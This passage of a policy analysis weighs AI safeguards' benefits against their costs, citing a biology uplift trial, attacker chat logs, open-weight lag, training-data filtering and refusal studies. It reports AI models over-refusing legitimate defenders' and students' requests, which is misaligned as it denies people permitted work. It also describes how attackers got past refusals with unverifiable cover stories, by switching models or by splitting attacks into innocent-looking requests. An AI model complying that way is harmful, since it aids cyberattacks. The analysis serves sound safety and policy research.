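The researchers had access to models with the safety classifiers turned off, so classifiers blocking the participants' questions can't explain the small benefit. The models may still have had refusal training, but it would probably have allowed the tasks, which were standard laboratory work. The trial therefore comes close to measuring how much a model without safeguards could help a novice, which is the most help that a perfect safeguard could prevent.

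By that measure, blocking novices in mid-2025 probably averted little harm from laboratory work of this kind. In the illustrative safety case, the unguarded model made success more than nine times as likely. Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate for the three central tasks is only 1.3 times. If the safety case used that estimate, the unguarded model would add about $11 million of expected damage a year, well within the $50 million limit. Even at 2.35 times, the top of the plausible range, it would add about $47 million.

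The trial also casts doubt on the guesses used in such a calculation. Before the results came in, subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models would complete the central tasks. They overestimated the internet group's rate by a factor of nearly two and the model group's by a factor of five.

Participants' accounts suggest why the models helped so little. Both groups rated YouTube their most useful resource, perhaps because videos can show manual skills that are hard to describe in text. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners had no easy way to notice.

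Models help novices more with work on paper. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. In AISI's research, non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol. AISI also says that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more did better. Hong and colleagues found no link between model use and performance in the one task where they could test for it. AISI's report gives too little detail about its internal studies to explain the difference.

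None of this settles how much a novice would gain now. The trial used models from mid-2025, and both the models and people's skill with them have improved since. Participants also didn't have to find materials or set up a laboratory, and a model might or might not help with either. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. The result is good evidence that high scores on biology tests exaggerated what novices could do with the models of that time, but it does not justify removing a safeguard from a much more capable model, especially when a rare success could kill a great many people.

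### What attackers' records reveal

AI prompt logs from attackers' machines provide direct evidence of how hackers deal with safeguards. Cisco Talos, the threat-research group that complained that guardrails obstruct defenders, studied these logs. The attackers had exposed the files online by mistake, a Talos researcher explained in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* concludes that safeguards gave little protection. Most attackers didn't need a sophisticated jailbreak, because the model accepted an innocent explanation it couldn't check. This is the problem of missing context that Narayanan and Kapoor described, and it let attackers of every skill level through.

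What the attackers did next depended heavily on their skill. One man with little understanding of programming got a model to build a tool for flooding websites with traffic. The model began refusing his requests only after the basic tool worked, but the refusals made it harder for him to fix and extend it. A French-speaking attacker with moderate skills turned public research on a software flaw into an automated system for stealing passwords and other secrets. The system listed 9,180 target machines, and its files contained data from 54 of them. The most skilled groups built systems that could carry out an entire intrusion without human involvement. Talos examined one such operation and found almost no sign that safeguards had interrupted it.

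Some refusals did hold. One model refused to run an attack program against a live website without written authorisation or to make a form for stealing passwords, although it helped the same user with other attacks. Another attacker abandoned a model that kept refusing and finished the work on an unrestricted one. In these logs, lack of skill held novices back more than safeguards did. Developers who design safeguards to stop amateurs hope for nearly the opposite, but Talos's cases concern hacking and fraud, where safeguards have generally been weaker than in biology.

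Developers' reports show a similar range of attackers. Google says it has identified what it believes is the first case of criminals using AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw. The group planned to use the exploit against many targets at once, and Google thinks it may have prevented this by discovering the exploit early. Google also says it uses what it learns from misuse to strengthen its classifiers and its model. These reports, along with the biological requests Anthropic disclosed, show that dangerous people try to use commercial models. They can't show what share of those people a safeguard stops, because developers can report only the misuse they notice.

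A more serious gap in Talos's sample is that it leaves out people who gave up when a model refused to help. Suppose that 100 people consider a cyberattack and ask a model for help. Sixty give up when it refuses, and forty persuade it and carry on. The sixty never build a tool or attack anybody, so they have no server of stolen data to expose by accident. If investigators later recover the logs of eight attackers, all eight will come from the forty. The safeguard will seem to have stopped nobody, although it stopped 60% of those who tried. Investigators would find the same eight logs if the sixty had never existed, so they can't use the logs to tell a useful safeguard from a useless one.

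People who never ask because they expect a refusal leave even less evidence. The sample probably also underrepresents the most careful attackers, who are less likely to leave their files exposed. It may therefore understate both what safeguards prevent and what experts can do.

The developer has a record of the sixty refusals, but each one looks much like a refusal to a curious student or a security researcher. Even if the developer could identify the people who meant harm, it couldn't count every refusal to them as a prevented attack, because some of the attacks would have failed anyway. It could learn more by following accounts after a first refusal to see whether the user rephrases the request, turns to harmless work or stops sending requests. A user who stops may have given up or found another model.

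## Whether blocked attackers turn to other models

The value of a safeguard depends heavily on w, the share of blocked attackers who get equal help elsewhere. People who think safeguards are pointless tend to assume w is close to 100%, while defenders tend to assume it is much lower.

### The marginal-risk argument

Researchers first developed this argument for a different decision, whether developers should publish their models' weights. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made it in a policy brief, *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*. According to the summary in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), they argued that people should judge an open model by how much risk it adds beyond that of closed models or older technology. A model that can describe a dangerous virus adds little risk if an encyclopedia describes the virus equally well.

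Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into a six-step method. An analyst specifies the threat, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The analyst then looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily people could defend against it, and states the remaining assumptions and uncertainties. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They said those six were insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk, though being incomplete did not make them wrong.

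Kapoor and colleagues rated the added risk from open models as considerable for sexual images of people who had not consented. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, but open image models let people without any skill make them of a particular person. They rated the added risk as low for finding software flaws automatically, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the new ones too. When they made this second rating, in February 2024, they knew of no attacker who had used an open model in this way, and they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Models have become far better at finding flaws since then, so the rating is a poor guide to the current risk.

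If publishing a model adds little risk when its abilities are already easy to find elsewhere, then blocking those abilities in one model also removes little risk. Anthropic relied on this reasoning when it replied that weaker models could find the flaws described in Amazon's report.

However, the argument can excuse every developer when it is applied to one company at a time. Suppose ten models would all give an attacker the same help. Each developer can truthfully claim that its own safeguard would prevent nothing, because the other nine models remain available. But if all ten added safeguards, the attacker would have no model left to turn to. Another problem is that users can alter an open model after its release, so *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a comparison on release day doesn't settle how much harm will follow. It adds that most evaluations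 still don't compare models systematically with the alternatives.

### How much switching reduces a safeguard's value

In the earlier invented example, the safeguard stops attempts that would have caused $8 million of harm, and wrong blocks cost legitimate users $2.5 million. Only w varies in the table.

| Blocked attackers who get equal help elsewhere (w) | Harm prevented | Net value |
|---|---|---|
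| 0% | $8 million | $5.5 million |
| 50% | $4 million | $1.5 million |
| 69% | about $2.5 million | about zero |
| 90% | $0.8 million | minus $1.7 million |
| 100% | none | minus $2.5 million |

Few attackers find help that is exactly equal, so it is more realistic to split w into two parts. Let t be the share of blocked attackers who switch, and q the share of the expected harm that they can still do with the substitute. The harm prevented is then:

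A × s × H × (1 − t × q)

If 80% of blocked attackers switch to the other model and can do 60% as much harm with it, the safeguard prevents about $4.2 million in harm, for a net value of about $1.7 million. If the other model improves until they can do 95% as much harm, the safeguard prevents $1.9 million and its net value falls to about minus $0.6 million, even though neither the safeguard nor the attackers' behaviour has changed.

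The share of attackers who switch can also mislead when a few attackers are much more dangerous than the rest. For example, 799 of the 800 blocked attackers might be petty fraudsters who easily switch to another model, while the last would have caused half of the total harm and finds no substitute. More than 99% of the attackers would have switched, but the safeguard would still have prevented $4 million of harm. A high rate of switching among ordinary criminals is therefore weak evidence about how well a safeguard prevents rare catastrophes.

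### How far open-weight models trail

How good a substitute blocked attackers can find depends largely on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January. The gap on its index, which combines many tests, was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) noted that the lag had grown slightly since October 2025.

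In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of how far open models trail closed ones at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. AISI also tested the models on attacks against simulated company networks, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in these tests as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months, so the gap appeared to be closing.

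Later figures are less clear. In August, Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.2, announced GLM-5.3. By Z.ai's own scores, the new model beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known flaws but trailed both on a test of exploiting them, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model for cyber work but placed it six to seven months behind the best closed models. Epoch and AISI used different tests, so their estimates don't establish that the gap has widened again.

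All these figures depend on the choice of test. The newsletter Interconnects notes that standardised evaluations run models in a simple setup, without the more elaborate software that developers train them to use. Comparisons on private questions suggest that public tests could understate the lag by almost half, perhaps because developers prepare their models for those tests.

Measuring the lag in months can also obscure a large difference in ability when closed models improve suddenly. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and cautioned that its estimate does not predict whether open models will make similar jumps. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a new leading open-weight model tested in July, was still far below the latest closed models. CAISI, the US centre,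 had reached a similar conclusion about GLM-5.2.

If attackers could switch models without difficulty, a safeguard on the best closed model would keep from them only the abilities that closed models had gained in roughly the last four to seven months. It may keep even less from them, because the closest substitute could be a closed model with weaker safeguards, such as Grok 4.5 in FAR.AI's tests, rather than an open-weight model.

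### What a lead of some months buys

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, a period in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers have anything similar without safeguards. For example, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, after it gained access to the model Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase both to more capable models and to its engineers' better methods of directing them and filtering out false reports.

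Repairs like these make a temporary lead useful even after it ends. If a new model can find 1,000 flaws in a country's software, and defenders with early access repair 15% of the remaining flaws each month, 522 are left after four months and 321 after seven. Attackers who get an equally good open-weight model four to seven months after the defenders would find about half to a third of what they would have found at the start.

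Nobody can patch the human body the way they patch software, so a method for making a pathogen more infectious works as well after seven months as on the first day. Delay still postpones the danger, and governments could use the time to tighten checks on DNA orders or develop vaccines, but those defences usually take much longer than a few months. A safeguard that holds attackers back for half a year is therefore probably more useful in cybersecurity than in biology, even though a biological attack could do far more harm.

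The advantage in cybersecurity depends on people installing the fixes. Attackers can see from a published fix where the flaw was, but until recently few people had the skill to exploit it. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes and 8 of 21 fixes to the core of Windows. Anthropic's public models could also do this with their safeguards off, though less often. Epoch has since found that GLM-5.3 can do the same with Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. It produced exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each.

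That result made a reassurance from July out of date. In SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep said that GLM-5.2 had beaten Anthropic's coding tool at finding one common type of flaw, but that no open-weight model came close to Mythos at producing working exploits. Starting from a published fix is easier than finding an unknown flaw, so GLM-5.3 has not necessarily caught up with Mythos, but attackers can already use it against people who are slow to update.

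Many defenders are slow, and many never get early access. A critic of open releases remarks in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. ORF Middle East, a think tank, says that only a few hundred approved organisations can use the most capable American models for cyber work, and that nobody compiling such a list can predict who will be attacked next. Everyone else benefits from the head start only if the approved organisations repair software that others use too.

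### Whether open-weight models can carry lasting safeguards

Switching would matter less if the substitutes had effective safeguards, but at present they offer little protection. AISI met almost no resistance when it tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 helped with exploits and offensive operations without objecting. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't monitor how people use the model, close their accounts or withdraw the copies, so any lasting safeguard has to be part of the model itself.

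Filtering the training data is the most promising way to build a safeguard that is hard to remove, because a user can't recover knowledge that the model never had. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with knowledge related to biological weapons. Their filter first searched the training data for characteristic terms that a language model had extracted from about 24,000 documents on dual-use biology. More than 90% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look. A small classifier, trained on examples that experts had labelled, then read the rest to separate dangerous material from ordinary biology. The whole filtering process took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train a model.

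O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. One learned from the unfiltered data. For the strictest filter, they skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word search had flagged, over 8% of the total. They tested the models on WMDP, the public set of questions about hazardous knowledge that Anthropic also used. A model could score 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so they removed questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. They also used a version in which the model couldn't compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Filtering caused no measurable loss of general knowledge.

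The more important result is that filtering withstood far more further training than earlier safeguards did. Researchers usually measure durability by the number of training steps a safeguard survives, where a step is one small adjustment of the model's parameters. In earlier studies, as O'Brien and colleagues summarise them, safeguards added after the main training failed within several hundred steps or fewer. Those methods seem to hide the dangerous knowledge without removing it. The filtered models still had little of that knowledge after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text. Circuit breaking, a rival method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics, soon failed even when the further training had nothing to do with biology. A company that adapts such a model for its own work could therefore remove the safeguard by accident.

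A user can get around filtering by supplying the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each with a scientific abstract that contained the answer, and the filtered models performed well when they could read the abstract. Circuit breaking mostly prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied documents. This gap may matter less than it seems, since a person who can find the right document already has the information, though a beginner might still need the model to explain how to use it.

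The experiment also used only small models with no chatbot training, and tested them with quiz questions about a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. Filtering seems to work for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing abusive text. It would probably be harder to apply to hacking, because hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming.

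Even a durable safeguard gets weaker over time, because the attacker's costs keep falling. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* ran for about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which might cost $200 to rent. Suppose a developer wants to keep the computing cost of an attack above $10,000 for three years. If that cost falls by a factor of 1.4 a year, as it might with cheaper hardware alone, the attack has to cost about $27,000 today. If better algorithms raise the factor to 4.2, it has to cost about $740,000. Nobody would pay more to break a safeguard than to train a similar model without it, which limits how much protection any such safeguard can provide. That limit falls as training gets cheaper, and better AI assistants reduce the expertise an attacker needs.

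O'Brien and colleagues think suitable training material could be harder to get than computing power. They cite the WMDP questions and documents, which cost more than $200,000 to make. Material on real weapons would require rarer expertise, but once someone had assembled it, they could share it. The study also doesn't establish whether larger models would be harder to retrain or would learn the missing subject faster.

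Filtering would also have to become common before it affected whether attackers switch models. An attacker can choose any published model, so one unfiltered model of similar quality undoes the benefit of filtering the others. Z.ai showed some caution with GLM-5.3 by giving selected security partners early access and delaying the release of the weights by two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. But two weeks adds little to a lag of several months, and once the weights are public, attackers can avoid any control that depends on Z.ai's servers by running the model themselves.

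### What is known about switching

There is little direct evidence that blocked attackers change models. The cases Cisco Talos reported, including the attacker who abandoned a model that kept refusing, show that some attackers switch, but not how many. ORF Middle East claims that restrictions have "relocated the frontier rather than curtailing attacks", citing Chinese laboratories' lead in open-weight models. That lead suggests where the alternatives come from, but doesn't show what attackers did when a model refused them.

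Better-documented cases involve legitimate users, such as Hugging Face during the July attack. Revolut, a bank, moved 2,000 engineers from American models to Chinese open-weight ones and cut its coding costs by 90%, according to Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*. This suggests the substitutes are good enough for much everyday programming, but Revolut had technical staff and switched to save money. None of these accounts measures what share of blocked attackers switch, how long they take or how much less harm they do afterwards, so any value for w is a guess.

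Attackers need a lot of hardware to run the best open models privately, which limits who could switch. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports on a Mozilla study that put the lag at 4.4 months, but only for models running on a provider's servers. The best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top of Mozilla's chart, and the best for a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. Mozilla's own setup for Kimi K3 lists at least 64 specialised chips. An amateur with a gaming computer would therefore be much more than four months behind, although Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year.

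Most attackers could avoid the hardware problem by renting access to a model, and the price would not deter them. At advertised prices, one of AISI's long network attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But a company that rents out a model can keep records and close accounts, as Kapoor and colleagues noted of hosting services, so an attacker who wants both the best open model and complete privacy still needs money and technical skill.

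Businesses also find open models harder to run. According to Mozilla, 73% of large enterprises had adopted closed AI, while 57% used open models. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* attributes the difference mainly to the work of deploying and managing open models. Criminals face fewer of these difficulties than banks do, because criminals' systems don't have to pass audits or run reliably every day. The difference is therefore evidence that switching takes some effort, but weaker evidence that the effort stops attackers.

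How much attackers lose by switching models depends on the task. A fraudster who wants a persuasive email loses almost nothing, because models have written those well for years. Someone trying to break into well-defended software with a new exploit loses more, at least until open models catch up. A novice working on a pathogen may lose the most from a small drop in quality, since beginners can't easily spot a model's mistakes. But AISI and Epoch's cyber comparisons don't measure the lag in biology, and AISI warns against extending its results to other abilities. The loss is therefore least certain for biological weapons, the threat Anthropic's strongest safeguards were built to stop.

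## What safeguards cost legitimate users

Few people who use a general-purpose model mean any harm, so even an accurate classifier blocks many more harmless requests than harmful ones. How much that matters depends on how badly a mistaken block affects the user and how much harm the blocked attacks would have done.

### The arithmetic of rare misuse

Suppose a model receives a million requests, ten of them harmful, and its classifier blocks 95% of the harmful requests and 0.5% of the harmless ones. On average, it blocks 9.5 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so about one blocked request in 530 is harmful. If each wrong block costs a user $5, users lose about $25,000 in total. To break even, the classifier must prevent about $2,600 of harm with each harmful request it blocks.

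The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests stopped | Break-even harm averted per request stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 9.5 | $2,600 |
| The classifier catches all ten harmful requests | 5,000 | 10 | $2,500 |
| 100 of the million requests are harmful | 5,000 | 95 | $260 |
| The classifier blocks 0.05% of harmless requests | 500 | 9.5 | $260 |
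| A wrong block costs $50 | 5,000 | 9.5 | $26,000 |

Removing nine-tenths of a safeguard's false positives lowers its break-even point tenfold, while catching the last few harmful requests barely changes it. Someone who judges the safeguard by what gets through would care much more about catching every harmful request, because that removes the remaining risk.

A wider safety margin can be worth having on average even when the extra protection it adds is expensive. Suppose the developer makes the same classifier stricter, so that it catches 99% of harmful requests but wrongly blocks 2% of harmless ones. For every million requests, it now stops 0.4 more harmful ones and wrongly blocks 15,000 more harmless ones. Those extra blocks cost $75,000, or nearly $190,000 for each additional harmful request stopped.

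For biological weapons, even that cost could be worthwhile. If an attack would do $1 billion of damage, the original safeguard breaks even if about one in 380,000 of the requests it stops would have led to an attack, and the stricter setting breaks even at about one in 5,300. For scam emails, preventing an average of $2,600 in damage per stopped request is a demanding standard, since many of the emails would have fooled nobody. The figures double if half of the blocked attackers get equal help elsewhere.

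### Refusals in a student cyber-defence competition

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) measured models' refusals to help people with a legitimate purpose. They work at Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers. They examined how three models from 2024 answered 2,390 requests for help with defensive work at the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live systems from professional attackers.

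The models refused 12.2% of the cybersecurity requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%. The models most often refused to help with system hardening, which means changing a computer's settings to make it harder to attack. They refused 43.8% of those requests, compared with 34.3% for analysing malware, 18.9% for responding to an attack and none for reading system logs.

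The AI models refused 30.5% of requests that contained attack vocabulary, such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", and 11.2% of the rest. This vocabulary seems to account for few of the refusals, although Campbell and colleagues call it the dominant predictor. The overall refusal rate was 12.2%, so only about 5% of the requests can have contained any of the 11 words they searched for, and those requests account for fewer than 40 of the 291 refusals. A statistical model that used only the attack words and claims of authorisation predicted refusals little better than chance, while one that used the meaning of the whole request did well. The AI models seem to have refused requests that resembled attacks in substance, whatever words the students used.

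Models refused 21.8% of requests from students who said they had permission, for example by writing that they were on the "blue team" of defenders, compared with 11.6% of other requests. When the researchers reworded the refused requests to remove these claims, the rate fell to 13.7%. But because they reworded only requests that a model had already refused, the rate could not have risen, and some of the requests might have succeeded on a second try with the original wording, which the researchers don't report testing.

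The refusal counts are also uncertain. Campbell and colleagues used software that looked for phrases such as "I can't help", and checked it against human readers on 200 answers. The software marked 50% of them as refusals and the readers 35%, so the researchers conclude that their rates are upper bounds. That doesn't follow, because the sample can't be typical of the full set, in which the software marked only 12.2%. The reported agreement implies that the software wrongly marked 35 answers and missed five refusals. If the researchers drew half of the sample from answers the software had marked and half from the others, the two kinds of error would roughly cancel out across the full set. The researchers also give conflicting accounts of what they counted. The paper includes vague, unhelpful answers in the 12.2%, while *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) says that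 the figure covers only outright refusals.

The study is good evidence that models of that generation often refused defenders' requests, but it has little bearing on the separate classifiers that developers now use, since these refusals probably came from the models' own training. It also doesn't establish how much the refusals hindered defenders. Campbell and colleagues write that they compared each team's refusal rate with its competition score, which might have indicated whether refusals made teams lose, but they don't report the result.

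### What Fable 5 blocks on purpose

When Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic published a four-category list of the cybersecurity work that its classifiers should and should not block.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Making ransomware, sabotaging power or water systems, hiding malware from security software | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attacks that test a system's defences), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block it until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
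| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, repairing known flaws, taking malware apart, responding to an attack | Allow it, though the safety margin catches some |

Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, including ways of evading security software, but judges that attackers gain much more from them. For the high-risk category, it says that legitimate work differs from an attack in who is doing it and what authorisation they have, which a classifier usually can't establish.

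These categories affect what counts as a mistake. Anthropic uses "false positive" only for harmless requests that its rules don't intend to block. When Fable 5 blocks a penetration tester who has a signed contract, the classifier has done what Anthropic intended, even though the tester's purpose is legitimate. A developer could therefore eliminate every false positive in this sense and still turn away a whole profession. Because the tester loses the same time either way, f in the formula for net value should include both kinds of block.

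### Fable 5's record

At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that in the rest, users got essentially the full performance of Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. The figure includes correct blocks, so it isn't a false-positive rate. It also doesn't show how unevenly the blocks were distributed. An average of 5% could mean that every user triggers the safeguards in one session out of twenty, or that one user in twenty triggers them in every session. Biologists were closer to the second case, because the classifier at first diverted nearly all biology questions, including very basic ones.

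*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small outside test, tried to measure this cost using 15 multiple-choice exam questions in each of eight subjects. Fable 5 blocked 43 of the 120 questions, while the older Opus 4.8 answered all of them. The blocked questions were all 15 in high-school biology (including one about natural selection in giraffes), 11 in virology, nine in college chemistry and eight in college medicine. None were in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security.

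This is weak evidence. The headline rate of 36% depends on which subjects the tester chose, and a different mix could have produced almost any figure. Fifteen questions are too few to show that Fable 5 blocked school biology more than virology, since a gap of four questions could easily be chance. The result mainly confirms that Anthropic was blocking most biology at the time, as the company had said.

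The tester sent each question through Claude Code from an automated program. When a question was blocked, the program received an error message that mentioned a policy violation, not an answer from a weaker model. Anthropic's argument that a wrong block causes little disruption because of fallback therefore didn't apply. A person can reword a question after such a message, but according to the write-up of the false-positive measurement, an error in one step can halt a larger automated task.

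In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier on rules that describe harmless uses in more detail. In Anthropic's own tests, this reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September announcement of the next version, describes the improvement more narrowly, as 85% fewer triggers on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The narrower description better reflects who benefited, because the system still diverted professional research. Someone asking about a blood test should notice a large difference, but a virologist might notice none. Anthropic said Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional research or drug development.

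For cybersecurity, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1's new safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, but it also said that Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session, a count that would include correct blocks. Part of the reduction comes from new rules that allow Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, the human-readable form of a program. Anthropic had deliberately blocked some of that work, so allowing it reduces interventions without making the classifier more accurate. Penetration testing, writing exploits and searching compiled programs for flaws still trigger fallback.

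The gains probably address a real complaint. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). His company benefits when customers use several models, but he would also be well placed to notice when customers stop using one.

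### Whether Anthropic also reported missed harms

A developer can block fewer harmless requests by making its classifier more accurate or by making it less strict. Outsiders can't tell which it did without knowing what share of harmful requests the classifier caught before and after the change. In its August announcement about biology, Anthropic doesn't give those figures and says only that it checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. That would be true of a classifier that missed one harmful request in a thousand, and perhaps of one that missed one in ten. That difference matters most in biology, where a single missed request could do the most harm.

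Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 gives more evidence for cybersecurity, reporting both the share of harmful examples the classifiers flagged and the share of defensive work they blocked. For Fable 5.1, the share of harmful examples flagged reached the top of the scale. Fable 5.1 also blocked much less defensive coding than Fable 5, though still more than Opus 5. Anthropic had widened the safety margin because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking, so a more lenient setting alone doesn't explain the reduction in blocks.

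Anthropic also tested the safeguards against deliberate attempts to get round them. In one test, an attacking AI model could make 400 calls to the guarded model, see which ones the classifier blocked and return to an earlier point to try something else. Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5. An outside company, Trajectory Labs, spent roughly 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to make Fable 5.1 reproduce exploits for known flaws. Its testers didn't get a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone or find a universal jailbreak.

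The testers reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic concluded that one involved finding and repairing a flaw, which its rules permit. In the other ten, the testers had divided an attack into separate requests that each looked defensive or educational, such as asking for a repair and a program to test it. Anthropic's rules allow those requests too, so the company could stop this method only by blocking more ordinary repair work or by getting better at recognising when a series of innocent-looking requests adds up to an attack.

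The developer chose both the harmful and the harmless examples in the system card, and another AI model categorized much of the real traffic. A classifier can score perfectly on examples like those in its training data and still miss a new kind of request. The results are therefore encouraging for known attacks, but they don't show what share of harmful requests the classifier misses in everyday use. Measuring that would require someone to identify the harmful requests it missed.

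### Whether fewer refusals mean more misuse

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found almost no correlation, across 21 open-weight models, between how often a model refused harmless requests (over-refusal) and how often it gave harmful answers to toxic ones (harmful compliance). The correlation was r = −0.032, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 would mean that models with more over-refusal always had proportionately less harmful compliance. A strong negative correlation would have fit the view that developers can reduce wrong refusals only by letting more harm through, in which case safety would unavoidably burden honest users.

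| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures, so a model of that size doesn't have to refuse many harmless requests to avoid harmful answers of this kind. Airavata did badly on both, so frequent refusals are poor evidence that a model is safe. Some over-refusals were misunderstandings. For example, Llama-2 refused to explain how to "kill a Python process" (stop a running program) because it misread the request as asking for advice on harming a living being.

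The near-zero correlation is less solid than these examples because it depends heavily on Airavata, which refused harmless requests almost four times as often as any other model. Without it, the published rates for the remaining 20 models give a correlation of about −0.40. This means models that refused more had a moderate tendency to comply with fewer harmful requests, though with so few models the pattern could still be chance. The measure of harm is also uncertain. Al Hasan and Biswas had two AI models grade the answers, and their grades matched closely for refusals (r = 0.990) but much less for harmful compliance (r = 0.356).

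Comparing different models also doesn't show what happens when a developer adjusts one of them. Fast typists may make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have practiced more, but each typist still makes more mistakes when hurrying. Similarly, a developer can still face a trade-off when adjusting a finished classifier, even if better-trained models do well on both measures. The audit used general prompts about toxic content, not prompts about cybersecurity or biology, where harmful and harmless requests are harder to tell apart.

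Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, came closer to testing the trade-off directly by adding 11 defences to the same six open-weight models. The most effective, Self-Defend, has the model examine a request's purpose before answering. It reduced the share of unsafe requests that the Mistral model accepted from 28% to 1%. On Gemma the share fell from about 11% to zero, but Gemma then refused more than half of a set of safe requests that contained alarming words. Another defence, which rejects text with unusual wording, blocked many ordinary requests but reduced the share of unsafe requests that Mistral accepted only from 28% to 27.5%.

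These results fit the history of Anthropic's classifiers, whose later designs refused fewer ordinary requests and seemed harder to break. A developer may be right that its false positives are unavoidable with its current settings, but that may no longer be true next year.

### Who can get looser safeguards

Verified access is another way to reduce the burden, and it doesn't rely on claims typed into a prompt. The older models that Scale tested may have treated such claims as suspicious. Mythos 5.1 has the opposite weakness. Anthropic found that it accepts claims it can't check somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. Campbell recommends handling authorisation separately from the text of the request, as verified access does.

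Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is for people whose security work the classifiers interrupt, such as authorised penetration testing or checking whether a flaw is exploitable. Ordinary secure programming doesn't require it. Starting with the Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 models, Anthropic describes three levels of access, where there used to be one. Organisations that use the API or the Enterprise plan can apply for any level. Only one level, Defense Access, is open to applications from customers on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans and from individuals, including independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters.

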